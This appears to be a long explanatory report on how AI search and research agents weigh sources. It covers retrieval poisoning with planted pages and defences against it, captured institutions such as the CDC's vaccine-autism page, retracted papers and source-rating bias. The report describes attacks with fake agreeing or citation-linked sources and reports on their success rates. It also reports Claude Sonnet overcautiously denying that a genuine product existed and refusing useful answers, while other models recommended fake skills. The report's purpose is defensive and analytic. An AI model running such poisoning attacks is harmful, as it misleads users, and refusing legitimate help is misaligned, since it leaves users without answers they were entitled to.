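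GDI's own headline figure is higher, at about 70%, but it counts every answer that repeated a contested claim, including those that did so to question it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. That is a good answer when no better evidence exists. Mistral's answers varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

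GDI also tested whether blocking known propaganda sites would help. With a blocklist of 191 sites, these sites appeared in Claude's search results in one of 34 matched cases, down from 30. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is small, but it shows that blocking known propaganda sites doesn't necessarily remove their claims, perhaps because other sites repeat them.

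State-linked sources can also reach users without a data void. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, often on well-documented subjects. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told users that these sources were state-linked.

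### Outvoting a planted page

Some defences try to limit how much any one document can influence the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called RobustRAG. Suppose a search for the highest mountain returns six passages, including a planted one that names Mount Fuji. An ordinary system gives the model all six at once, so the planted passage can affect how the model reads the other five.

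RobustRAG instead splits the passages into three pairs and has the model answer from each pair separately. However persuasive the planted passage is, it can corrupt only one answer, so at least two of the three should still name Everest. The software then counts how many answers contain each important word and discards the rare words. "Everest" appears in two answers and "Fuji" in one. The model writes the final answer from the remaining words, without seeing the passages again.

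This makes it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct no matter what a limited number of planted passages contain. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG got 71% right when there was no attack, and Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct under attack. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used models that are now old, and mostly assumed one planted passage among ten.

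Answering from separate groups has a cost. If one passage says who founded a company and another says where that person was born, an agent may need both to say where the founder was born. Reducing answers to keywords also loses information, which is a particular problem for long answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, try to avoid this by filtering out suspicious documents and then giving the model the full text of the rest. Their method has four steps:

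1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The software finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model writes the final answer from that group.

In an example where two of five documents are corrupted, two groups tie for largest: documents 1, 2 and 3, and documents 1, 2 and 5. The method chooses the first group because document 3 ranks above document 5.

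If the contradiction checker were perfect, this would remove every planted document as long as fewer than half of the documents were planted. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance that any planted document gets through shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. The checker they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test but only 70% accurate on deliberately difficult examples, which may be closer to what an attacker would write.

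The method also assumes that honest documents agree. This holds for a fact like the height of a mountain, but honest reviewers often recommend different password managers, and the checker could treat their answers as contradictions. The planted pages would then have an advantage because they all recommend the same product.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence should use search rank. Shen and colleagues think it should, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, so an attacker should find the top positions hardest to reach. Xiang and colleagues don't count rank as reliable evidence, because attackers can manipulate it. Even using rank only to break ties helps an attacker who reaches the top. *The Synthetic Web* reports that one false article at the top of the search results misled most models, and that recent defences are largely untested against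 highly ranked misinformation.

### When the planted pages are the majority

Both methods rely on planted documents being outnumbered. Xiang and colleagues state the condition precisely: the *useful* honest passages must outnumber the planted ones. Honest pages that don't answer the question don't count. These invented examples show what happens when an agent takes a simple vote among ten search results:

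| Planted | Honest and useful | Honest but irrelevant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Truth, 7 to 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | Truth, 5 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Attacker, 3 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | Attacker, 1 to 0 |

In the third row, the attacker wins with only 30% of the results. The last row resembles Germain's experiment, in which one page was enough because nothing contradicted it. The guarantees don't cover such cases, and no method of counting the same pages could fix this, because a rule that looks only at the votes can't tell which claim is false when three pages support one and two support another.

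These defences are usually tested against smaller attacks. *PRA-RAG*, a newer defence from July 2026, limits planted texts in its default tests to 20% of the results, rounded down, which is one of the eight texts each search returns. It may work well under those conditions, but SearchGEO's strongest attacks planted three results out of ten, which is more than the one-fifth limit in Shen and colleagues' proof.

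Requiring more than one supporting page would have stopped Germain's claim, since only his own page supported it. But an attacker can meet any minimum by publishing more pages, and the rule would also exclude true claims that only one good source has reported. Counting independent origins instead of pages would be better, but attackers hide the connections between their pages. Chen and colleagues recommend checking provenance, independence and citation chains, but did not test whether these checks would have stopped their attacks.

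If an agent can't establish who is behind the pages that support a claim, it shouldn't accept the claim just because there are many of them. It can look for evidence that an outsider can't easily create, such as an entry in an official register or a test by a known laboratory. If it finds none, it can report the claim as unconfirmed, as Claude did with Volnoye.

### Warnings and excessive suspicion

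A simpler defence is to warn the agent. Chen and colleagues added a prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. The prompt told three models to rank sources by quality, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The table shows attack success without and with the warning.

| Model | All attacks | Three fake sources that agree | Three linked by citations |
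|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

The warning helped all three models overall, but it did not help Gemini against linked sources. This may be because the prompt asked for several sources that confirmed one another, and the attacker supplied sources that appeared to do so. An instruction to find independent sources works only if the agent can tell whether they are independent.

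The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models in the standard set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. This lowered overall attack success for DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised it slightly for Gemini. Attacks using forged authorities succeeded against Gemini in 59% of cases with OpenClaw and 27% without it. The researchers didn't identify the cause, so a developer can't assume a defence that works with one model will work with another.

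Suspicion can also make an agent reject legitimate things. OpenClaw lets users install add-ons called skills. Chen and colleagues asked two of their most resistant models to recommend skills for ten high-stakes tasks. In one condition the search results were real, and in the other they included three fake sources promoting an invented skill.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real results: gave a useful answer | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
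| Real results: denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted results: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Sonnet resisted the attack but was no help to users with genuine questions. GPT-5.4-mini was helpful when the results were real, but it told users to install fake software whenever an attacker promoted it. It had resisted more than 99% of the attacks in the main test, probably because it already knew the established supplements and password managers. That knowledge would be little help with add-ons for a new product. In another test on three families of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Sonnet accepted none.

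Sonnet's excessive suspicion may be limited to certain products and tasks. It did not wrongly reject Hermes Agent, a similar product, in any of three clean cases, or other developer tools in any of eight. When four of the OpenClaw tasks were changed so that the skill would only read information, Sonnet stopped denying that the software was legitimate, but it still failed to give a useful answer in three. Caution about risky actions is reasonable, since installing a malicious skill could do far more damage than reading a misleading article. But Sonnet could have confirmed that OpenClaw exists while declining to recommend a particular skill.

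An attack success rate of zero is therefore poor evidence of good judgement unless the tester also measures how often the agent rejects genuine sources. On the ten OpenClaw tasks, Sonnet refused and GPT-5.4-mini helped whether or not the results contained fakes, so the user couldn't tell from either model's response whether a skill was real. An agent could do better by looking for the skill in the developer's own documentation, which an outsider can't easily edit.

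## What should an agent do when a trusted institution goes wrong?

Going to the official source is a good defence against planted pages, but it fails when the official source is wrong. The usual checks are then misleading. The site is genuine, and the institution earned its good record before things went wrong. Other sites repeat its statements because their writers trust it, so the agent finds agreement that all comes from one source. An allowlist can make matters worse by sending the agent straight to the official page.

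### Capture, error and correction

In a 2006 review of research on regulatory capture, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defines the term narrowly as monopolies coming to manipulate the agencies that regulate them, and broadly as special interests influencing any kind of state action. Capture matters to a research agent when it affects what an institution publishes. An institution is a captured source if an interest, such as a company, a political party or an official with a fixed opinion, controls or influences it and distorts its output.

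A trusted institution may be captured by an outside interest, but it may also make an honest mistake or change its position for good reasons. In all three cases, an agent may at first see only a respected body contradicting its peers or its own earlier statements, but it should respond differently to each. After an honest mistake, it should correct the claim and keep most of its trust in the institution. After a justified change, it should adopt the new position. After capture, it should distrust whatever the institution publishes on matters the interest cares about, including statements that nobody has checked yet.

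### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November, officials rewrote the page to say that the evidence does not support the claim "vaccines do not cause autism". Their reason was that research had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines, and they added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change, according to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*.

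The health department justifies the change by citing the Data Quality Act, a law on the quality and objectivity of information from federal agencies. A spokesman, Andrew Nixon, told CBS News that the change was a "common-sense update" that reflected a commitment to transparency. On the page itself, the department alleges that the CDC made the old claim to prevent vaccine hesitancy, in effect accusing the earlier CDC of distorting what it published too.

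The page offers several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence on the page | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| Four reviews from 1991 to 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against whooping cough | Leaves the question open for these vaccines, but doesn't support a link |
| One study found a threefold risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination | A 2014 review judged this insufficient evidence |
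| Autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines have both risen since the 1980s | Very weak, as the page itself concedes that correlation does not prove causation |
| A large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines includes some higher rates in its supplementary tables | The study reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, and a search through many subgroups will usually find a few high rates by chance |
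| Reviews found no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | Strong evidence against a link, which the page plays down because the studies are observational |

The department is right that the evidence is stronger for MMR than for some other individual infant vaccines. But its claim that authorities ignored contrary studies doesn't fit its own account, in which reviewers examined two such studies and gave reasons for discounting them.

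The central argument, that studies have not ruled out a link, is also much weaker than it sounds. No study can rule out an arbitrarily small effect, so the statement would be true whether or not vaccines caused autism, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Studies can, however, limit how large an effect could be. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. In the original paper, the autism rate among children who had the MMR vaccine was 0.93 times that of other children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). An increase of more than a few per cent would be hard to reconcile with that result. The CDC's new summary of the MMR evidence omits this study.

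Scientists and medical bodies overwhelmingly rejected the change. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism*. In December 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) published its expert committee's analysis of 31 studies, which again found no causal link, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. The two bodies probably counted many of the same studies, so an agent should count each study once as evidence rather than count each body separately. Nixon did not reply when KFF Health News asked him for a specific study that showed a link. Children's Health Defense, the campaign group that Kennedy founded, welcomed the new page.

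The page has changed again since then, but not in substance. Its main heading still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. In April 2026, the CDC explained in the footnote that the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reported in July that the agency had altered the page but kept its main claim. By September, the CDC had replaced the footnote's explanation with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The department had also promised a comprehensive assessment of those causes. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that as of August, Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines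 and autism.

An agent that read only the heading would tell its user that the CDC still rejects a link. If it read the whole page and summarised it faithfully, it would get full marks for citation support but pass on a misleading claim. A good answer would give the scientific evidence first, then explain that the CDC's page now departs from it.

No published test seems to have measured how chatbots or research agents handled the change. Most of the models in *Whose Facts Win?* preferred government sources, which suggests that some agents would give the new page a lot of weight. But models' training data also includes decades of material that contradicts the page, which should make them less likely to accept it. A developer could test this by giving an agent the old and new versions in separate runs and comparing its answers.

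### How far should the distrust spread?

Researchers disagreed about how far to trust the CDC's other work. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), the epidemiologist Maureen Durkin said most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate and helpful, apart from the vaccine update. David Mandell, a professor of psychiatry, thought people could no longer trust the agency's public information, even though many excellent scientists still worked there. Former CDC officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) distrusted the agency only on certain subjects, including vaccine safety.

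Durkin's position fits the evidence better than a blanket rejection, at least for unaltered pages. Kennedy has strong views on vaccines but presumably few on how to treat a snake bite. The agent should therefore consider which subjects the interest concerns and when it gained control. It should be wary of CDC statements on vaccines from 2025 onwards and much less wary of older ones. This is one practical way around the generality problem, because the agent can use the interest to decide which statements to group together. However, the boundary between these groups can move. HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* reports that officials also removed a page explaining why the CDC recommended COVID-19 vaccination in pregnancy.

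The psychiatrist Eric Fombonne told The Transmitter that he would trust new CDC findings only if the researchers specified their analyses in advance and released all their data and code. An agent can check for both. This test also lets good scientists keep their credibility under bad leadership, because it depends on how they reached a finding, not on who runs the agency.

### How a long record hides a sudden decline

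An agent that stores track records might be slow to notice a change like this. Suppose it has credited an institution with 980 true statements out of 1,000, and the institution then becomes only 30% accurate on one topic. If the agent checks n further statements, all on that topic, the institution's running average will be about:

(980 + 0.3n) ÷ (1,000 + n)

The average falls below 90% only after 134 checks, about 94 of which find false statements. If the agent had instead credited the institution with 49 true statements out of 50, also 98%, the average would fall below 90% after seven checks.

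| Starting record | Checks before the average falls below 90% | Checks before it falls below 50% | False accusations that push an honest source below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 of 1,000 | 134 | 2,401 | 89 |
| 49 of 50 | 7 | 121 | 5 |

The last column shows that false accusations discredit an honest source more easily when the agent has a short memory. Five mistaken or malicious fact-checks would be enough with the short record, compared with 89 with the long record. These figures assume that the agent records each accusation as a false statement and records nothing else in the meantime.

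The delay matters because the agent trusts the institution far too much in the meantime. For claims that are as likely to be true as false beforehand, a 98% record corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49, and a 30% record to about 0.43. If an agent gave a claim a 20% chance of being true and the institution then endorsed it, the agent would raise that chance to 92% when it should have lowered it to 10%.

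Keeping a separate record for each topic helps, because an institution's accuracy on food poisoning then can't mask its errors on vaccines. The agent can also keep the long record and estimate the probability that the institution's accuracy has changed. Suppose accuracy collapses from 98% to 30% on one topic in 1,000. A false statement is 35 times as probable after a collapse as before it (70% ÷ 2%), so three in a row multiply the odds of a collapse by 35 × 35 × 35, or about 43,000. This raises the probability of a collapse from 0.1% to 98% after three checks instead of 134.

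But the calculation assumes that every check is correct. If the checker misjudges one statement in ten, each apparent error multiplies the odds of a collapse by only about 5.7. Three in a row raise the probability to 16%, and five raise it to 86%. The checks must also be independent, so five complaints from one campaign group shouldn't count as five separate checks.

### When the outsiders were right

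An agent that always sided with official bodies against their critics would have got an important question wrong in 2020. On 28 March, WHO declared on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, and advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. Many scientists who study aerosols, the tiny particles that float in air, thought people were also catching the virus by breathing in particles that lingered indoors. If so, ventilation mattered much more than the official advice implied.

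Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton made this argument in a July 2020 commentary that 239 scientists supported. One piece of evidence was a choir practice in Washington State that March, which one person attended with symptoms. Investigators later identified 53 confirmed or probable cases among the 61 people who attended. Soon after the commentary, WHO acknowledged that airborne spread was possible in some indoor settings. In 2021 it revised its public advice to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, and that December it used the word "airborne".

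This looks like an honest error rather than capture. It came partly from an old rule in medicine that only particles smaller than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) stay in the air for long. Much larger particles can too. Historical research by Katherine Randall and colleagues found that the rule confused the size of particles that stay in the air with the size that reaches deep into the lungs.

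Kennedy and the aerosol scientists both accused health authorities of overlooking evidence, so an agent can learn little from the accusation itself. But their claims fared differently when people tested them. Outbreak investigations and laboratory measurements increasingly supported airborne spread. Researchers have tested the proposed link between vaccines and autism since around 2000, and large studies have repeatedly failed to find it. Much of the evidence on airborne spread was still to come in April 2020, but an agent could have reported then that WHO rejected airborne spread, that specialists disputed this, and that opening a window was an easy precaution in the meantime.

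### Signals of capture

Several signs could alert an agent to capture, but most would also flag some legitimate corrections.

| Signal | Present in the CDC case? | Would it also flag a legitimate correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal without new evidence | Yes | Sometimes, if the correction comes from rereading old evidence |
| Disagreement with peer bodies abroad | Yes | Yes, if the institution is the first to correct a shared error |
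| Departures of staff | Yes | Sometimes, if a reformer replaces people who defended the error |
| A difference from archived versions | Yes | Always |
| Conflicts of interest | Alleged | Often, since most parties to a dispute have some interest |
| Statements against the publisher's own interest | Yes, on the MMR vaccine | These help to identify what is true and rarely count against a correction |

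A reversal without new evidence is probably the most useful of these signs. The reviews that the CDC's page relies on date from 1991 to 2021, and none found a link. A legitimate correction can also rest on old evidence, as the five-micron rule shows, but then somebody can usually identify the mistake in the earlier reasoning. The agent should look for that explanation and test it. The department said the CDC had claimed more than the studies could prove. That is partly fair for individual vaccines, but it doesn't justify suggesting that studies support a link.

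An agent can easily check whether an institution disagrees with foreign institutions, but one that disagrees may still be right. In early 2020, Japan's health authorities told people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. This advice differed from WHO's emphasis and was better.

An agent can learn more from whether an institution's experts took part in a decision than from mass layoffs, which can have many causes. The CDC lost about a third of its staff in 2025, according to KFF Health News. Demetre Daskalakis, a senior official who had resigned that August, told NPR that the change "blindsided" the agency's career scientists and that they had no part in writing the page. Two current employees told NPR anonymously that the agency's vaccine information was no longer credible. Because they risked their jobs by saying so, their statements are stronger evidence than a former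 official's criticism.

Archived copies of a page show what changed and when, and they preserve the old text with its references, but they don't show whether the change was justified. An agent could routinely compare versions of any official page that its conclusion depends on, and investigate only when the page's position has reversed.

Conflicts of interest are harder to use. Fombonne alleged in The Transmitter that Kennedy and others had a hidden conflict through lawsuits over aluminium in vaccines, and critics of vaccination make similar allegations about scientists funded by manufacturers. Dal Bó notes in a review that officials who move between a regulator and the industry it oversees may bring expertise as well as bias. A conflict of interest should therefore prompt the agent to look more closely at the evidence, but shouldn't decide the matter. Attempts to suppress other people's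 evidence are more worrying. Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted* reports that in 2025 Kennedy called for a journal to retract a Danish study that had found no link between aluminium in vaccines and chronic disease, and that the journal refused.

A statement that hurts the publisher's own case deserves extra trust, because the publisher had a reason to leave it out. For example, the rewritten CDC page still reports that reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with a high strength of evidence. But the agent has to work out whose interests are at stake. Admitting a past error usually hurts the institution, as it did WHO. Kennedy's department lost nothing by criticising the CDC's earlier leaders, so its "admission" deserves no extra trust.

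These signals also tend to occur together. A new leader, whether a reformer or a propagandist, may cause a reversal, a wave of resignations and a dispute with foreign agencies within a few months. An agent that multiplied a likelihood ratio for each one, as if the signals were independent, would become far too confident that the institution had been captured.

### Retracted and mass-produced papers

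Peer-reviewed journals also have a good reputation, but they publish some bad papers that stay in circulation for years. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* describes a 2010 study that reported three times the odds of autism among boys who had a hepatitis B vaccine in their first month. The study relied on only 31 cases of autism. Adam Capps, a cybersecurity expert who looks for errors in published research, reported problems to the journal in June 2024. The journal retracted the paper in May 2026, over the authors' objections. In those 23 months, CDC officials included the study in a review for the agency's vaccine advisers. In September 2026, the CDC's autism page still described what appears to be the same study, without mentioning a retraction.

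*BMJ Public Health* was also slow to retract a paper that people had used to link COVID-19 vaccines to deaths. It withdrew the paper in August 2026, more than two years after a researcher first raised concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* (2026). Newspapers had covered the paper in 2024, and a witness had cited it at a Senate hearing. An agent may therefore find the paper's claims in a news story that has no retraction notice.

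AI tools have often missed retractions even when a notice existed. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They ran each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the concerns. The model had no search tool, so it could not have looked up recent notices. *MIT Technology Review* tested tools that do search, using questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus, a search engine for research, cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus later reduced its count to 5 by adding better retraction data, not by using a better model. Newer tools may do better still.

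An agent can look up each paper in a retraction database shortly before it answers. This takes little effort and is much more reliable than relying on the model's memory. The lookup can't catch a paper that a journal has yet to retract, such as the hepatitis B study between 2024 and 2026. Capps had posted his criticisms on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, so an agent could search there as well. It should judge the criticisms on their merits, because anyone can accuse a sound paper of error. The agent can confirm some weaknesses for itself, such as a sample with 31 cases.

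Mass-produced papers are harder to detect because most never draw an individual complaint. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues examined 341 formulaic papers that used NHANES, a large US health survey. Each paper linked a single factor, such as a blood measurement, to a single disease. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Anyone who tests enough pairs of factors and diseases will find some links by chance. When the researchers corrected for this in 28 papers about depression, only 13 of the results remained statistically significant.

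Several of these papers draw on the same survey, so their agreement may look like stronger confirmation than it is. An agent should look for a study of different people before telling its user that a link is established.

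## Do trust rules lock in the standing of established institutions?

An agent that relies on institutions with good records can overlook newer or smaller sources that are more accurate. It cites the trusted sources more often, and those citations may bring them readers and links, which search engines treat as signs of quality. Sources the agent never consults get no chance to build a record. If most agents follow similar rules, outlets that were well known when developers wrote the rules could keep their lead for years without deserving it.

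### An agent that never tries the newcomer

Suppose an agent can answer a certain kind of question from either of two outlets. It always uses the one it rates higher, and later learns whether the answer was right. The established outlet was right in 90 of its 100 past statements, but its accuracy has fallen to 85%. The newcomer is right 95% of the time, but it has no record, so the agent rates it at a neutral 50%.

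The agent starts with the established outlet, and its rating of that outlet gradually falls from 90% towards 85%. The rating stays well above 50%, so the agent never tries the newcomer. It keeps making 15 errors in every 100 answers when it could be making 5, and its records contain no sign of the problem.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally trying an option that looks worse. Suppose the agent uses the lower-rated outlet for one question in 20, and treats its initial 50% as a record of one true statement and one false one. After m tries, the newcomer's rating will be about:

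(1 + 0.95m) ÷ (2 + m)

After ten tries, or 200 questions, the newcomer's figure is 87.5%, just above the established outlet's 86.7%, so the agent switches to the newcomer. The table shows the expected errors over 10,000 questions, including a case where the newcomer is actually right only half the time.

| Rule | Errors if the newcomer is 95% accurate | Errors if the newcomer is 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
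| Always use the higher-rated outlet | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Use the lower-rated outlet for one question in 20 | about 570 | 1,675 |

Exploration prevents about 930 errors if the newcomer is good and causes 175 if it is bad, so it reduces errors on average if the newcomer has at least a 16% chance of being good. Many unfamiliar websites are probably less likely than that to be good. But the agent can limit the errors by dropping any newcomer that gets fewer than eight of its first ten answers right. A bad newcomer will then usually cause only three or four errors, and the agent will wrongly drop a good one about 1% of the time.

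Somebody who asks about a drug dose should not be put at risk to test a new source. A developer can avoid that by having the agent record what the new source says while still answering from the trusted one. This takes extra searches but adds no errors to the answers. It works only for questions whose answers later become known, such as who won an election, and a source with a good record on those may not be as reliable on other subjects.

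### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar pattern in science. Famous scientists got more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, which made them more famous still. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton thought it was unfair to individuals but partly useful to science, because nobody can read everything and a famous name helps an important finding spread.

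The effect of prestige is hard to measure because famous scientists may do better work. To separate the two, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues published a study in 2014 of papers that scientists had written before they won a prestigious appointment. Other researchers cited these papers slightly more often for a short time after the appointment, even though the papers had not changed. The increase was larger when the quality of a paper was uncertain, and an agent that finds an unfamiliar page is usually uncertain about its quality.

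Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in AI search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared news outlets' web traffic with how often seven AI systems cited them. The study measured concentration by summing the squares of the outlets' percentage shares, so four equal outlets score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a single outlet scores 10,000. AI citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, and the difference was greatest in countries where traffic was least concentrated.

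If readers followed these citations, the leading outlets' advantage would grow. Carragher did not test this, because that would require data over time. People who get an AI answer click through to publishers less often, so a citation may bring few readers. *Answer Bubbles* also found, using 11,000 real queries, that AI systems differ sharply in which sources they cite, so an outlet that one system doesn't cite may reach people through another.

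### Can a rule be unjust to a source?

In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape. She argues that besides wronging him by convicting him, the jury wrongs him as a knower, meaning someone with knowledge to share.

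Fricker does not count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. On her account, an agent that rates an unknown newspaper at 50% for lack of evidence does it no injustice, even if the newspaper deserves 95%. However, her idea of prejudice covers more than hostility to a social group, and her examples include journal referees who dogmatically dismiss work based on a research method they dislike. Such judgements are prejudiced partly because they resist contrary evidence. An agent that never tries new sources has no feelings about them, but its low rating of them is just as hard to change because it never collects the evidence that could raise it.

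Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that judgments of credibility can be unjust even when no hearer is prejudiced. People may reasonably treat education as a sign of credibility, but if a society denies some groups a good education, members of those groups will be believed less often through no fault of their own. Links, ratings and coverage in English are similar signs of credibility for publishers, and a Quechua-language radio station in Peru might have none of them even if it reports accurately on its district.

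Anderson's account fits agents better because it puts the responsibility on the people who design the system and could change it. Under this account, a low rating can still be just, for example when a supplement seller's claims have repeatedly proved false.

### Which outlets lose out?

In Latin America, language models seem to draw on local news outlets less than search engines do. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, asked three search engines and four language models (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) about 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine countries. For local users, 41.3% of the news from search engines was local. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models, which also returned a less diverse set of news sources. Results for other users, such as tourists, were inconsistent.

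These figures don't show that the models' answers were less accurate, since a foreign news agency can report an event correctly. But local reporters often have first-hand access and include details that others leave out. Similarly, the Icelandic AI service never cited the national public broadcaster.

An agent's sources can have a high average rating even if they come from relatively few sites. In the test by Ceron and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the largest share of highly rated sources, but it drew on only 802 different sites for factual questions, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude. Some of the gap may reflect how often each model searched. The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Ceron and colleagues describe as limited to Western sources. Under this measure, citing a good Kenyan newspaper that has no rating would not improve an agent's score.

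Political slant is fairly small when a model has articles from both sides in front of it. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about news from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event. They measured slant as:

(left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

The slant ranged from 5.0% to 10.6%. GPT-4o had a slant of 9.2%, so about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. Six conventional search methods stayed within 3 percentage points of zero.

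Most of the slant came from the outlets' names. It shrank when Dai and colleagues removed the names and largely reversed when they swapped them. GPT-4o could identify an article's political leaning only 64% of the time from the text alone, but almost always from the outlet's name alone. Telling the models to be unbiased made the slant worse in nearly every case. The models are now old, and the labels reflect American politics.

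The slant is much larger in live AI search. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that right-leaning outlets received only 0.3% to 1.2% of news citations, depending on the company, while left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3% and centrist outlets received the rest. The small preference that Dai and colleagues measured probably can't explain the gap, so much of it may come from which pages the search returns. Quality ratings may also explain some of it, since 90% to 96% of the cited news sources were rated high-quality.

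The most respected outlets don't always benefit. Carragher found that AI systems tended to favour a country's state-controlled media when asked in that country's language. FDD (2026), an American advocacy think tank, says chatbots cite state media partly because they are free, while many prominent Western outlets charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers.

### Wikipedia's list of rated outlets

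Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued for two decades about which sources to trust. When they repeatedly disagree about an outlet, they debate it on a public noticeboard, often for about a month. An editor who took no part then summarises the outcome, weighing the strength of the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. Editors of the English edition keep a list of outlets discussed this way, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which rules out most uses. In 2017, after years of debate, they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable.

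Editors can reopen a rating when circumstances change, and they often give an outlet separate ratings by subject, date or type of author. They rate Fox News separately for politics and science, and treat *Forbes* articles by outside contributors differently from those by its staff. They lowered their rating of the technology site CNET for the period after it began publishing AI-written articles. An outlet may be missing from the list because nobody has disputed it, so editors don't count its absence against it. Agents could treat unrated outlets the same way.

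Critics object that Wikipedia's rules exclude knowledge that nobody has published. In 2011 a project led by the researcher Achal Prabhala recorded people in India and South Africa describing things such as village games, and proposed using the recordings as citations. Some editors worried that other people could not check a recording the way they could check a book. The concern is reasonable, but communities that pass on their history mainly by word of mouth will struggle to provide sources that others can check that way.

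Editors of the English edition mostly discuss outlets that publish in English, so a good newspaper in Bengali is unlikely to appear on the list.

Others see political bias. A study of the English Wikipedia found that its news sources lean moderately liberal, even after accounting for their reliability (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Wikipedia’s news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*). The study did not settle whether this reflects the editors' views or the range of news available. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now a prominent critic, called in 2025 for the site to abolish its source blacklists. Critics can at least read and challenge the editors' arguments, which nobody can do with a preference that a model picked up in training.

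### The US government and NewsGuard

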